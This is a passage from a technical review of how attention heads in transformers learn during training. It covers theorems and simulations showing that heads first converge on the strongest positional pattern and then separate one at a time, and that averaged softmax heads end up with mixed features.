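Overlapping groups had a larger effect. Here the most important group covered positions 5 to 8 steps back, the second covered 3 to 6, and the third covered 1 to 4. Students with three and four heads both learned in stages, but in different orders. Yüksel and colleagues explain that it is no longer clear which positions matter most, and that the feature matrices and starting weights can influence which solution the model reaches.

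We can see the ambiguity by adding up the matrices that apply at each position:

| Steps back | Matrix applied to the token | Relative squared size |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | $F_3/4$ | 1 |
| 3, 4 | $(F_2+F_3)/4$ | 3.9 |
| 5, 6 | $(F_1+F_2)/4$ | 11.2 |
| 7, 8 | $F_1/4$ | 8.4 |

The sizes are based on the usual factor of 1.7 and the fact that large random orthogonal matrices are nearly perpendicular to each other. The strongest group is positions 5 to 8, but the strongest single positions are 5 and 6. Three heads can solve the task by learning the three overlapping groups, and four can solve it by taking one pair of positions each, so a fourth head is not really redundant here.

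This is the only test in which Yüksel and colleagues used more heads than groups. It does not show what a fourth head would do if the three groups were separate. The head might stay on the strongest pattern, share a weaker one or fade out, and the outcome matters for comparing heads with surplus hidden units. Their differential equations, analysed for a simplified version of the task, suggest that it would stay on the strongest pattern.

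Training with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW produced qualitatively the same stages, and removing weight decay made almost no difference. Neither test used the Muon optimiser, for which the linear-attention theory predicts that all heads learn at once. Transformers with two blocks also learned in stages, although the first stage was less pronounced.

### How much the starting weights decide

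In the main experiment, the importance of the groups determines the order in which the heads learn them. The starting weights determine only which head learns which group, and this does not affect the final function. When the groups are equally important or overlap, the starting weights can also influence the order of learning and, with overlapping groups, how the heads end up dividing them. Some starting weights can also remove the first phase altogether. Varre and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of in-context $n$-grams that has none of these stages because its initialisation pointed the heads at different tokens from the start.

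An independent set of experiments shows how random the order of learning can be when no pattern dominates. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads on sequences of 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A matrix of zeros and ones, fixed throughout a training run, determines which three input bits each output bit depends on.

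The loss stayed flat for long periods between sharp drops. At each drop, the model learned one row of the matrix, and with it one output bit. During one drop between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the attention of two of the eight heads narrowed from nearly uniform to the three input bits of the same row. These two heads learned one pattern together, like the heads in the competitive phase, but the other six did not. Runs with different starting weights learned the rows in different orders and at different times, as we would expect when every row contributes equally to the loss.

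The jumps are sharper than in the Markov-chain task, probably because finding two of the three relevant bits of a parity gives a head no information about the answer, whereas finding one useful position in the Markov chain can already improve its predictions. Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that the attention pattern was the obstacle by adding a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions, after which the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Adding more heads also made learning more efficient, while making each head larger stopped helping beyond a certain size.

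They found similar jumps in Pythia, a family of language models trained on ordinary text, which has ten training runs with different starting weights at each of several sizes. One test prompt contained a sequence of numbers and then most of the same sequence again, and the model had to supply the next number. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, depending on their starting weights. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but at different times.

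For individual runs, Baherwani and colleagues then took the last checkpoint before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads with those from the next checkpoint. This alone recovered most of the improvement. No single head was responsible, because the heads had divided the work. Some had learned to attend to the previous token and others to the token that the model had to copy, and the task required both. But the test compares only two checkpoints, so it can't show whether the heads had earlier shared a pattern, as heads did in the Markov-chain task.

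## Why gradient flow makes heads compete and then cooperate

In the Markov-chain experiments, the heads first gather on one pattern and then leave it one at a time. To explain this order, Yüksel and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simpler model whose gradient flow they could write out and partly solve.

### One teacher matrix at each position

The simplified input has $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, each a list of $d$ numbers. The target is a vector instead of a next token, and each group of positions shrinks to a single position. If we number the positions so that pattern $k$ sits at position $k$, the teacher computes

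$$y^*=\sum_{k=1}^{h} m_k V_k^*\,x_k+\xi .$$

The matrix $V_k^*$ determines what the teacher does with token $k$. Its squared entries add up to one, so $m_k$ alone sets the strength of the pattern, with $m_1>m_2>\dots>m_h$. The term $\xi$ is noise. Tokens after position $h$ don't affect the target.

The student has $h$ heads. Head $k$ has a value matrix $V_k$ and a list of $T$ trainable scores, which a softmax turns into attention weights $s_k$. These weights depend only on position and not on what the tokens contain. The student's output is $\sum_k V_k\sum_i s_k(i)\,x_i$, so the total matrix it applies to token $i$ is

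$$P_i=\sum_{k=1}^{h}s_k(i)\,V_k .$$

The teacher applies $G_i=m_iV_i^*$ to token $i$, or zero if the token is irrelevant. We can stack the $T$ matrices $P_i$ into one three-dimensional array, or tensor, $P$, and do the same for $G$:

$$P=\sum_{k=1}^{h}V_k\otimes s_k,\qquad G=\sum_{k=1}^{h}m_k\,V_k^*\otimes e_k .$$

Here $e_k$ is the list with a 1 at position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, and $V\otimes s$ is the stack whose $i$-th matrix is $s(i)V$.

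The student's error on a sequence is $\sum_i(P_i-G_i)x_i$, apart from the noise. Suppose that different tokens are uncorrelated and that the entries of each token are uncorrelated with variance one. When we square the error and average, all products between different positions vanish, and the population loss becomes

$$L=\tfrac12\|G-P\|^2+\text{constant},$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ adds up the squares of all entries and the constant comes from the noise. The tokens don't have to be Gaussian, because only their averages and correlations enter. Training the heads now amounts to approximating a fixed stack of matrices by a sum of $h$ products.

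### Why concentrated attention stops moving

Gradient flow on this loss gives each head two equations:

$$\frac{dV_k}{dt}=(G-P)\,s_k,\qquad \frac{ds_k}{dt}=\Pi(s_k)^2\;V_k^{\top}(G-P),\qquad \Pi(s)=\mathrm{diag}(s)-ss^{\top}.$$

In the first, a head's value matrix moves towards the attention-weighted average of the remaining errors $G_i-P_i$. In the second, $V_k^\top(G-P)$ is a list with one number $c_i$ for each position, calculated by multiplying $V_k$ and the error at position $i$ entry by entry and adding up the products. $c_i$ is large when the head's value matrix matches what position $i$ still lacks, so it acts as a pull on the head's attention.

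The factor $\Pi(s)$ is the derivative of the softmax. It appears twice, once in the gradient for the scores and once in the conversion of score changes into changes in attention. Entry $i$ of $\Pi(s)c$ is

$$s_i\Big(c_i-\sum_j s_jc_j\Big).$$

A position's score therefore rises if its pull exceeds the head's average pull, at a rate proportional to the attention $s_i$ the position already has. When all attention is on one position, the average equals that position's own pull, so the bracket is zero there, and $s_i$ is zero everywhere else. No score changes, and the head's attention stays fixed however strongly other positions pull.

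The slowdown is already severe before this point. If a head divides its attention between two positions, with a share $\rho$ on the second, then

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=2\rho^2(1-\rho)^2\,(c_2-c_1).$$

For the same difference in pull, a head with one per cent of its attention on the second position shifts attention about 640 times more slowly than a head that splits it equally between the two positions. Trained heads never put all their attention on one position, so they slow down but can still move attention away from it.

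The equation for the value matrix has no such factor, so a head that attends to only one position can keep changing what it does with that token. This matters once the heads begin to separate.

### Equal heads converge to the strongest pattern

Heads that start equal stay equal, so one pair of equations describes them all:

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=Gs-h\|s\|^2V,\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=\Pi(s)^2\big(V^{\top}G-h\|V\|^2s\big).$$

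The factor $h$ appears because every head contributes the same output, so the shared error shrinks $h$ times as fast as it would with one head.

Theorem 1 says where this system ends. It assumes that the common value matrix starts at least as aligned with the teacher's first matrix $m_1V_1^*$ as with any other $m_kV_k^*$, and that the common attention starts at least as high on position 1 as on any other. Then

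$$V\to\frac{m_1}{h}V_1^*,\qquad s\to e_1 .$$

All heads attend to the strongest position, and each holds $1/h$ of that position's pattern. The remaining loss is $\frac12(m_2^2+\dots+m_h^2)$, the same as one well-trained head would leave. In the terms Zhang and colleagues use for layers in general, the layer has reached a solution that needs only one head, although it has $h$.

The assumptions are mild for the usual starting point. Zero value matrices and uniform attention meet both conditions with equality, and training makes them strict at once. For short times $t$,

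$$V(t)\approx\frac tT\sum_k m_kV_k^*,\qquad s_k(t)\approx\frac1T+\frac{t^2}{2T^3}\Big(m_k^2-\frac1T\sum_j m_j^2\Big).$$

The values move first, towards a mixture of all the patterns, much as hidden units converge to a mixture of all the teacher units. The attention then changes according to the square of each pattern's strength. With strengths 2 and 1 and a third, irrelevant token, the brackets are 7/3, −2/3 and −5/3, so the heads start to shift attention from the other two positions to the first, even though the second token is useful.

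Two other analyses find the same order. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied one head that must find one relevant token among $T$. The head's attention receives no training signal until the value matrix has begun to align with the target. After that, attention and the value matrix speed up each other's learning, and the loss drops sharply. In their simulations, the initial plateau lengthened almost exactly in proportion to $T$ and to the square root of $d$. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses attention trained from small weights. In its model, the query and key matrices also stay close to their starting values during the first stage, while other weights align.

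The proof of Theorem 1 first shows that the ordering of the patterns can't reverse. If the alignment with pattern 1 ever equalled that with a weaker pattern, the equations would push pattern 1 ahead again, and the same holds for the attention. The proof then shows that a quantity measuring the reduction in loss keeps rising until the heads reach a stationary point. At any stationary point, a head can attend only to positions whose patterns have equal strength. Because the strengths all differ, it attends to only one position, which the ordering makes position 1.

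### How long nearly equal heads stay together

Real heads start with small differences. Theorem 2 compares them with a reference head that follows the equations above. If every value matrix and every list of attention weights starts within $\epsilon$ of the reference, then there is a constant $c_1$ such that

$$\|V_k(t)-V(t)\|\le\epsilon\,e^{c_1t},\qquad \|s_k(t)-s(t)\|\le\epsilon\,e^{c_1t}\qquad\text{for } t\le\frac{1}{2c_1}\log\frac1\epsilon .$$

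At the end of this period the differences are at most $\sqrt\epsilon$. Heads that start within $10^{-4}$ of each other stay within about 0.02 for the guaranteed time, and starting within $10^{-8}$ doubles that time. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the guaranteed time lets every head come as close as we like to the state in Theorem 1, so the theorems together cover the competitive phase from a nearly uniform start.

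The theorem gives only an upper limit on how fast the heads drift apart. It doesn't guarantee that they will drift apart, and separation may take much longer than the minimum time the theorem implies.

### Why one head can leave

The state in which every head shares pattern 1 is a saddle. The error at position 1 is zero, and the error at position 2 is the whole missing pattern, $m_2V_2^*$. Take two heads that have small leftover attention $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ on position 2, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the amounts of $V_2^*$ in their value matrices. As long as these numbers are small, the equations reduce to

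$$\frac{dv_1}{dt}\approx m_2\epsilon_1-(v_1+v_2),\qquad \frac{dv_2}{dt}\approx m_2\epsilon_2-(v_1+v_2).$$

Both heads still attend almost entirely to position 1, where any $V_2^*$ in their combined output is an error, so gradient flow keeps the sum $v_1+v_2$ near zero. Nothing limits the difference $v_1-v_2$, which grows at the rate $m_2(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2)$. The head with slightly more leftover attention gains a positive amount of $V_2^*$, and the other head gains a negative amount.

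The pull of position 2 on a head's attention is roughly $m_2$ times this amount, so it draws the first head towards position 2 and keeps the second head away. Identical heads have $\epsilon_1=\epsilon_2$, so neither gets ahead. This is consistent with the transformer that learned a single pattern when its heads started out equal.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a related alternation for hidden units, in which units with weights near zero grow independently until one becomes active, and the active units then reduce the loss together. In Yüksel and colleagues' model, however, the head that leaves is already active. It carries a share of the first pattern, so the other heads must take over that share and correct the errors it causes while it moves.

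### The equations for one departing head

To analyse the departure, Yüksel and colleagues start from a state in which $h-1$ heads are identical and attend only to position 1. The last head is close to them but has a little attention elsewhere. Write $V$ for the value matrix of each staying head, $V'$ and $s'$ for the departing head, and $a$ for the attention that the departing head still gives to position 1. The staying heads' attention is frozen, which leaves three equations:

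$$\frac{dV}{dt}=m_1V_1^*-(h-1)V-aV',$$

$$\frac{dV'}{dt}=Gs'-(h-1)\,a\,V-\|s'\|^2V',$$

$$\frac{ds'}{dt}=\Pi(s')^2\Big(V'^{\top}G-(h-1)\langle V',V\rangle\,e_1-\|V'\|^2s'\Big),$$

where $\langle V',V\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

The right side of the first equation is the error at position 1. It vanishes when

$$V=\frac{1}{h-1}\big(m_1V_1^*-aV'\big).$$

This formula describes the compensation that gives the cooperative phase its name. The staying heads supply whatever part of the first pattern the departing head no longer supplies, and they subtract anything else the departing head adds to token 1. With three heads, each of the two staying heads goes from supplying a third of the first pattern to supplying half.

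### Two heads with strengths 2 and 1

The example has two heads, two patterns with strengths 2 and 1, and one irrelevant token. The loss below leaves out the noise. The last three rows are states with the right matrix at position 1.

| State | Staying head | Departing head | Attention of departing head on positions 1 and 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero values | 0 | 0 | any | 2.5 |
| Both share pattern 1 | $V_1^*$ | $V_1^*$ | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
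| Midway, no correction | $2V_1^*$ | $V_2^*$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Midway, with correction | $2V_1^*-\frac12V_2^*$ | $V_2^*$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.125 |
| Split attention, larger value | $2V_1^*-V_2^*$ | $2V_2^*$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| One pattern each | $2V_1^*$ | $V_2^*$ | 0, 1 | 0 |

When the values are zero, the loss is $\frac12(2^2+1^2)=2.5$. When each head holds half of the first pattern, position 1 is correct and the missing second pattern leaves a loss of $\frac12\cdot1^2=0.5$.

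Midway, the departing head applies $\frac12V_2^*$ to each of the two tokens. At position 2 this is half of what the teacher does, so the error there is $\frac12V_2^*$, which adds $\frac12\cdot\frac14=0.125$ to the loss. At position 1 the same output is an error and would add another 0.125 without a correction. If the staying head moves to $2V_1^*-\frac12V_2^*$, the two heads' contributions at position 1 sum to exactly $2V_1^*$, and only the error at position 2 remains.

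The midway state is a convenient illustration of the mechanism, but the flow doesn't pass exactly through it. While the departing head's attention barely changes, its value matrix keeps growing. If the head starts with 1% of its attention on position 2, then by the time that share reaches 10%, $V'$ contains more than one full $V_2^*$. The staying head contains almost the same amount with the opposite sign, so the two heads cancel on token 1. The loss has fallen only a little by this point.

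The head also takes a long time to leave. Solving the equations for a small initial share $\epsilon$ gives a waiting time of roughly $1/\epsilon$ in this example, so a head with 0.1 per cent of its attention on position 2 takes about ten times as long to leave as a head with one per cent. For hidden units the wait grows only logarithmically. A head near the saddle must grow its value matrix before its attention can move, and the leftover attention sets the speed of that growth. In Chen and colleagues' in-context regression, the emergence time also depends inversely on the starting weights.

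### When the three equations describe the real heads

Theorem 3 is the counterpart of Theorem 2 for this phase. If $h-1$ heads start within $\epsilon$ of the ideal staying head and the last one starts within $\epsilon$ of the ideal departing head, then all deviations stay below $\epsilon e^{c_1t}$, again up to time $\frac{1}{2c_1}\log\frac1\epsilon$. The theorem adds the condition that the departing head's attention stays at least some distance $\delta$ from full concentration on position 1 throughout the run.

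This condition makes the guarantee weak near the saddle. The bound on $c_1$ grows like $1/\delta^2$, so halving the distance can cut the guaranteed time to a quarter, while the departure takes about twice as long. The theorem therefore covers a complete departure only if the other heads start extremely close to their ideal state. Simulations are needed to check whether the equations remain accurate for ordinary starting weights.

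### Where the departing head ends

The three equations are still hard to solve, so Yüksel and colleagues assume that the staying heads adjust much faster than the departing one. They set $V$ to the compensating value at every moment. The error at position 1 then disappears from the problem, and the departing head follows

$$\frac{dV'}{dt}=G_{(1)}r-\|r\|^2V',\qquad \frac{ds'}{dt}=\Pi(s')^2\big(V'^{\top}G_{(1)}-\|V'\|^2r\big).$$

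Here $G_{(1)}$ is the teacher's stack without the first pattern, and $r$ is the departing head's attention with the entry for position 1 set to zero. The factor $h$ from the equations for equal heads is gone. Only one head is learning the teacher's strongest remaining pattern, number 2, so it learns all of that pattern rather than a fraction $1/h$.

Theorem 4 states that this head converges to the second pattern,

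$$V'\to m_2V_2^*,\qquad s'\to e_2,$$

under these conditions:

- Among patterns 2 to $h$, the departing head starts at least as aligned with pattern 2 as with any other, in both its values and its attention.
- It starts with some attention on at least one position other than 1 and 2.
- The starting loss is already lower than the loss at the saddle.
- Its attention never returns to position 1 entirely.

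The condition on the loss is easy to make concrete. Suppose that the departing head has value matrix $V_1^*+\eta V_2^*$ in the two-head example and a share $\rho$ of its attention on position 2. The loss is below 0.5 only if

$$\rho<\frac{2\eta}{1+\eta^2}.$$

The head's old share of pattern 1 is useless at position 2, so moving attention there helps only if the head has already learned enough of pattern 2. With $\rho=0.01$, an $\eta$ slightly above 0.005 is enough. In the simplified equations, the attention hardly changes at first while $\eta$ grows at the rate $\rho$, so a head that starts with $\eta=0$ reaches this threshold after half a unit of time, however small $\rho$ is.

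### Zero loss before full specialisation

The condition about other positions looks technical, but without it the conclusion would be false. The table contains two states with zero loss, and only the last one gives each head its own pattern. In fact there is a whole family of them. For any share $\rho$ between zero and one, the departing head can have

$$V'=\frac{m_2}{\rho}V_2^*,\qquad s'=(1-\rho)e_1+\rho e_2,$$

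and the staying heads can cancel the unwanted output at position 1. All these students compute the teacher's function, so the gradient is zero at each of them.

If the two-head example had no third token, the flow would stop at one of these states. The equations imply that a departing head that starts with one per cent of its attention on position 2 would end with between 40 and 50 per cent there, and with a value matrix between 2 and 2.5 times $V_2^*$. The loss would reach zero, but the student would not have recovered the teacher's heads.

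A little attention on an irrelevant token prevents this. The head applies its value matrix to that token too, which is an error. To limit this error, $V'$ settles slightly below the size that position 2 needs, so a small error remains at position 2 and keeps raising its score. Nothing pushes the score of position 1 up or down, because the staying heads correct everything there. The ratio of attention on position 2 to attention on position 1 therefore keeps growing.

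The push fades as the head withdraws its attention from the irrelevant token. Much of Yüksel and colleagues' proof shows that it fades slowly enough for its total effect to be unlimited, so the share on position 1 goes to zero, but the proof gives no rate. The loss can be almost zero long before the attention map shows a clean division, so a run that stops at low loss may still have one head attending to two positions.

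### Later heads

The remaining heads leave pattern 1 in the same way. For the $n$-th pattern, Theorem 5 assumes that heads 2 to $n-1$ have already learned their own patterns, that one head is about to leave, and that all others still share pattern 1. A head that attends only to its own position has frozen attention and no error to correct, so it doesn't change. The departing head is then effectively trained against a teacher without the first $n-1$ patterns, and it converges to pattern $n$ under conditions like those of Theorem 4.

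The proof requires the departing head to have exactly zero attention on positions 2 to $n-1$, which other heads already attend to, but a trained softmax head always has some attention there. Yüksel and colleagues expect the argument to extend to this case but have not proved it.

If there are more heads than patterns, the equations predict that the surplus heads stay on the first pattern and keep equal shares of it, because the error is zero once every pattern has a head. With eight heads and three patterns, two heads would move to the other patterns and the remaining six would each hold a sixth of pattern 1.

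### The negative alignment in simulations and in a transformer

Yüksel and colleagues solved the full equations numerically for three heads, 40 positions and tokens with 50 entries. The strengths were 2.89, 1.7 and 1. The value matrices started at zero and the attention weights started uniform, apart from random differences of up to 0.001 before rescaling. With these strengths, the squared error $\|G-P\|^2$ should start at 12.24 and pause at 3.89 and at 1. The heads learned the positions in order of strength, and each stage took longer than the one before.

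They then restarted the simplified equations at the beginning of the second and third stages and compared the resulting curves with those of the full system. The simplified curves closely followed the full system's attention and its value matrices, including the temporary negative amounts in the staying heads. Because each stage began from the theoretical starting state, the comparison doesn't test whether errors build up from one stage to the next.

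Few theories predict that some heads will temporarily learn the negative of a useful pattern, so looking for this in a trained network is a more demanding test than looking for learning in stages, which many theories predict. Yüksel and colleagues trained the minimal transformer on the Markov-chain task from small weights and measured how closely each head's value matrix aligned with the three feature matrices. While head 2 was learning the second group, the value matrices of heads 1 and 3 became negatively aligned with the second feature matrix. Later, when head 3 moved to the third group, head 1's value matrix became negatively aligned with the third feature matrix.

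Head 2 did not have to compensate for head 3, because it attended to the second group, where head 3 had little attention left. Head 1, however, still attended to the first group, which head 3 was only gradually leaving. In the simulation, the negative alignment faded as head 3's leftover attention decayed.

The simplified model and the transformer agree on signs and order, but not on speeds or sizes. The transformer trains on a finite sample with a different loss, its groups contain two positions each, and its tokens are correlated because they follow a Markov chain. The compensation appears despite these differences, which is good evidence that the simplified model captures the mechanism.

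### Gaps between the theorems and a training run

No theorem shows that exactly one head leaves. Theorems 1 and 2 show that the heads get close to the shared pattern, and Theorems 3 and 4 start with one head already set apart. The small-difference argument above suggests how a head gets its lead, but it also allows other outcomes. By permutation symmetry, two exactly equal heads with more leftover attention than the rest would have to leave together and share the second pattern. Random starting weights make an exact tie impossible, but the theorems don't establish how large a lead a head needs to leave alone.

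The assumption of two speeds is also an approximation. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the staying heads remain within a bounded distance of their compensating value, but the bound needn't be small. The staying heads always lag slightly behind that value, which leaves a small error at position 1 that slows the departing head. Expanding the three equations near the saddle shows that the departing head's value matrix initially grows at $(h-1)/h$ times the speed in the simplified equations, which is half the speed for two heads and two thirds for three. The lag changes the timing of the departure but not the patterns involved.

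The teacher's matrices are orthogonal, meaning that $\langle V_j^*,V_k^*\rangle=0$ for different patterns, so learning one pattern doesn't change the pull of the others. The transformer experiments come close to this, since two random orthogonal matrices with 50 rows, each scaled to size one, typically have an inner product of about 0.02. Patterns that resemble each other could behave differently, as happens with hidden units when the angle between teacher vectors is small.

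The theorems determine which pattern comes first only when the patterns differ in strength. If two patterns are equally strong, the argument that a head must end on a single position also fails, because a head that splits its attention between the two tied positions can be stationary too. The competitive phase still occurred in the minimal transformer with equally important groups, although the proof does not apply there.

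## When head outputs are simply averaged: mixed and redundant heads (2026)

In Yüksel and colleagues' model, the heads that stay on a pattern use their value matrices to correct the errors of the head that leaves. Sagitova and colleagues studied a layer without value matrices, so its heads cannot correct each other in this way. The layer averages what the heads copy, so every head counts equally in every output, even if what it copies isn't useful. These heads also start together and separate later, but most softmax heads end up with a mixture of features.

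The task extends the one in which Marion and colleagues' heads had to find a single informative token. Marion and colleagues motivated it with sentiment analysis, where changing one word can reverse the right answer. In the extended version, each sequence has $L$ tokens of $D$ random numbers, and one token at a random position $j$ also carries a signal

$$\hat k=\sum_{f=1}^{F}\theta_f\,k_f^* .$$

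The hidden directions $k_f^*$ have length close to 1, are nearly perpendicular, and are the same in every sequence. The position $j$ and the weights $\theta_f$ vary between sequences. The model must output the whole token $X_j$.

Most of the results concern two kinds of signal. The flipping signal has two directions. Its first weight is always $\sqrt{\nu_1}$, and its second is $+\sqrt{\nu_2}$ or $-\sqrt{\nu_2}$ with equal probability. In the Gaussian signal, the weights are independent normal variables with mean zero and variances $\nu_f$.

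Each head is a single vector $k_h$ that gives token $X_\ell$ the score $k_h\cdot X_\ell$. The layer's output is

$$\hat y=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{softmax}(Xk_h)_\ell\,X_\ell .$$

This is attention with a query that doesn't depend on the input. DETR, an object-detection model, uses such queries in its decoder, and each one stands for an object to find in an image.

### From 20,000 weights to seven numbers

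When $D$ is large, different tokens are nearly perpendicular and have squared lengths close to $D$. The squared error, divided by $D$, then depends only on how much attention each token receives:

$$\mathcal E=\Big\langle\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(\delta_{\ell j}-a_\ell)^2\Big\rangle .$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the average of the heads' attention weights on token $\ell$, and $\delta_{\ell j}$ is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. With ten tokens, the loss is 0.9 if the heads spread their attention evenly and zero if they all attend only to the right token.

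The attention weights depend on the overlaps $m_{hf}=k_h\cdot k_f^*$ and on the parts of the head vectors that lie outside the hidden directions. With two heads and two directions, there are four overlaps and three numbers describing the remaining parts. When $D=10{,}000$, these seven numbers replace 20,000 weights.

Sagitova and colleagues prove that training on a fresh batch at every step follows gradient flow in these few numbers if the learning rate divided by the batch size is much smaller than $1/D$. Their theorem for heads corresponds to the one Goldt and colleagues proved for hidden units.

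### Two stages in a run with 10,000 dimensions

If the average signal is not zero, the gradient at the start of training pulls every head towards it equally. For the flipping signal, the average is the constant direction, so all heads develop the same overlap with that direction, up to differences of order $1/\sqrt D$, in a time that does not grow with $D$. Because the learning rate has to shrink as $D$ grows, this takes slightly more than order $D$ examples.

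The heads' overlaps with the flipping direction start at about $\eta/\sqrt D$, where $\eta$ is the initial length of the head vectors. These overlaps grow exponentially at some rate $c$, so the heads separate after a time of about

$$\tau_s\approx\frac1c\ln\frac{\sqrt D}{\eta}.$$

The total is then about $D\log D$ examples. With $\eta=1$, going from 10,000 to a million dimensions makes the wait 1.5 times as long and requires about 150 times as many examples. The logarithm arises for the same reason as the one that lengthens the plateau of hidden units.

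Sagitova and colleagues checked both stages in a run with $D=10{,}000$, ten tokens, two heads and a flipping signal with $\nu_1=\nu_2=2$. They used batches of 10,000 sequences and a learning rate of 0.02, so one unit of training time is 50 steps. The heads began to align with the constant direction at a time of about 1. Their overlaps with the flipping direction stayed near zero until about 10, or five million sequences, when one head moved towards its positive side and the other towards its negative side. The theory matched the simulated curves closely, but only when it started from the simulated network's actual overlaps, because the time at which the heads separate depends on them.

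The theorem for the common stage holds for any non-zero average signal, but the argument for the separation assumes that the average signal and the starting vectors are small. The heads then separate close to zero, where the loss has a simple expansion. The run above does not meet these assumptions but still follows the predicted pattern, which is evidence that the pattern also occurs outside the cases covered by the theory.

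The figure of $D\log D$ examples is also slightly stronger than what has been proved. The lemma behind it gives $D^{1+2\zeta}\log D$ for any $\zeta>0$. The lemma covers zero-mean signals, and its proof shows only that the heads escape with probability above some positive constant. Sagitova and colleagues expect the same reasoning to work for signals with nonzero mean, but have not proved this.

They also conjecture that the separation is sharp, meaning that $\tau_s$ divided by $\ln(\sqrt D/\eta)$ approaches the fixed value $1/c$. A heuristic calculation and simulations with 100 runs per setting support the conjecture. As the starting vectors got shorter, the average rescaled time approached the same value for every $D$. The scatter between runs also shrank, but it vanished only when $D$ grew too.

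A test with MNIST images of handwritten digits gave a similar result. Each sequence had five patches of 784 pixels, four of pure noise and one of noise plus a faint digit. Sagitova and colleagues treated the average image of each digit as a feature and trained ten softmax heads. As the starting vectors got shorter, the rescaled time at which the heads separated along each feature settled at a fixed value, which differed between digits. The timing theory therefore does not depend on the artificial distributions of $\theta$, although the other patches were still pure noise. The test measured when the heads separated, not which features each head combined.

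### Strong features first

For a Gaussian signal the average is zero, so the common stage disappears and the heads stay near zero until they separate. With the constants that Sagitova and colleagues derive, the loss near zero is

$$\mathcal E\approx1-\frac1L+\frac{L-1}{H^2L^2}\sum_f\Big(1+\frac{\nu_f}{L}\Big)\Big(\sum_h m_{hf}\Big)^2-\frac{(L-1)(L-2)}{HL^3}\sum_f\nu_f\sum_h m_{hf}^2 .$$

The last term rewards any head for aligning with a feature, in either direction, in proportion to the feature's variance. The term before it penalises the sum of the heads' overlaps, because heads aligned in the same direction also respond to the noise in the same way, and these responses add up in the average. If half the heads align with a feature and half align against it, the noise responses cancel and the penalty vanishes. The heads therefore tend to split into two equal groups with opposite signs.

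For such a split, the overlaps grow at the rate

$$c_f=\frac{2(L-1)(L-2)}{HL^3}\,\nu_f .$$

With five tokens, four heads and variances of 8 and 2, the rates are about 0.38 and 0.10, so the weaker feature would take four times as long to emerge if the features did not interact. In Zhang and colleagues' linear attention, the same ratio of variances gave a factor of 16.

Sagitova and colleagues expand the loss again around a state in which the heads have already learned some features. They find that each learned feature slows the growth of the rest. Two features with equal variance emerge at the same time. If the weights $\theta_f$ are correlated, the heads learn the eigenvectors of the weights' covariance matrix, starting with the one of largest variance.

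With a flipping signal, how much the heads separate also depends on the relative strengths of the two directions. In tests with two heads, the heads' final vectors were more alike when the constant direction was stronger than when the flipping direction was stronger.

### Heads that combine features

After the first split, a softmax head does not specialise in one feature. In Sagitova and colleagues' numerical solutions, the heads split evenly along every feature in turn. With two features and four heads, the final heads point along

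$$e_1+e_2,\qquad e_1-e_2,\qquad -e_1+e_2,\qquad -e_1-e_2,$$

where $e_f$ stands for hidden direction $f$ and the lengths may differ. With three features and eight heads, all eight sign combinations appear. Together the heads have found every feature, but no head matches a single one. In terms of the outcomes for hidden units, this is mixing. It differs from in-context regression, where one head can end up with each task.

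Part of the explanation is that the expansion around a state with some learned features contains a term that penalises a new split for repeating an old one. If two heads have taken the positive side of feature 1 and two the negative side, the least penalised split along feature 2 divides each pair, producing the four combinations above. If the heads repeated the first split instead, two would point along $e_1+e_2$ and two along $-e_1-e_2$, and a signal such as $e_1-e_2$ would match none of them.

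However, this penalty would also allow one pair of heads to learn $\pm e_1$ and another pair to learn $\pm e_2$. The way the heads grow probably prevents this. Near zero, every head's overlap with feature 1 grows at the same relative rate, so all heads join the first split and none is left to learn feature 2. By contrast, in linear attention with separate keys and queries, a head with a small lead can become the only one to learn a direction.

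Averaging also makes it inefficient to give a weak feature its own head. Suppose the signal in a sequence is $3k_1^*+k_2^*$. A head of length 1 along $e_1$ gives the right token an advantage of 3 in the score, where the noise has size 1, and a head of length 1 along $e_2$ gives it an advantage of 1. Heads of length 1 along $e_1+e_2$ and $e_1-e_2$ give advantages of 2.8 and 1.4. The mixed pair loses 0.2 on its better head but gains 0.4 on its worse one, and the average weights both heads equally.

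Mixed and single-feature heads do equally well when the signal is Gaussian and its features are equally strong. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of such a signal, so rotating all the heads together leaves the loss unchanged. Four heads along $\pm e_1$ and $\pm e_2$ therefore have the same loss as the four combinations.

With eight heads and random starting weights, some runs initially put too many heads on one side of a feature. Later in training, the extra heads crossed to the other side, after which the split was even and the loss was lower. Sagitova and colleagues call these movements excursions. They observed excursions in numerical solutions but have no theorem that guarantees them, because the final arrangement depends on the starting weights and on the shape of the loss far from zero.

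### The cost of a redundant head

A head that points along $e_1$ is useless whenever the signal points along $-e_1$, because the right token then gets the lowest score. Its softmax weights over the tokens still add up to one, and the layer still includes its output in the average.

Take ten tokens and two heads with opposite vectors. Let one attend fully to the right token, and let the other spread its attention evenly over the nine wrong ones. The average attention is 1/2 on the right token and 1/18 on each wrong one, so the loss is

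$$\Big(1-\frac12\Big)^2+9\Big(\frac1{18}\Big)^2\approx0.278 .$$

The useful head alone would have zero loss, but both heads are needed because in another sequence the sign is reversed and the partner is the useful one. Without noise, no other length of the two vectors gives a lower loss. With noise, long vectors are worse, because the wrong head then concentrates on whichever wrong token happens to have the highest score. If it attends to only one wrong token, the loss is 0.5.

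The same formula shows why excursions help. With eight heads and a strong signal along one feature, a split of five against three gives a loss of 0.16 when the larger group is right and 0.43 when the smaller group is right, or 0.295 on average. An even split gives 0.278 whichever group is right.

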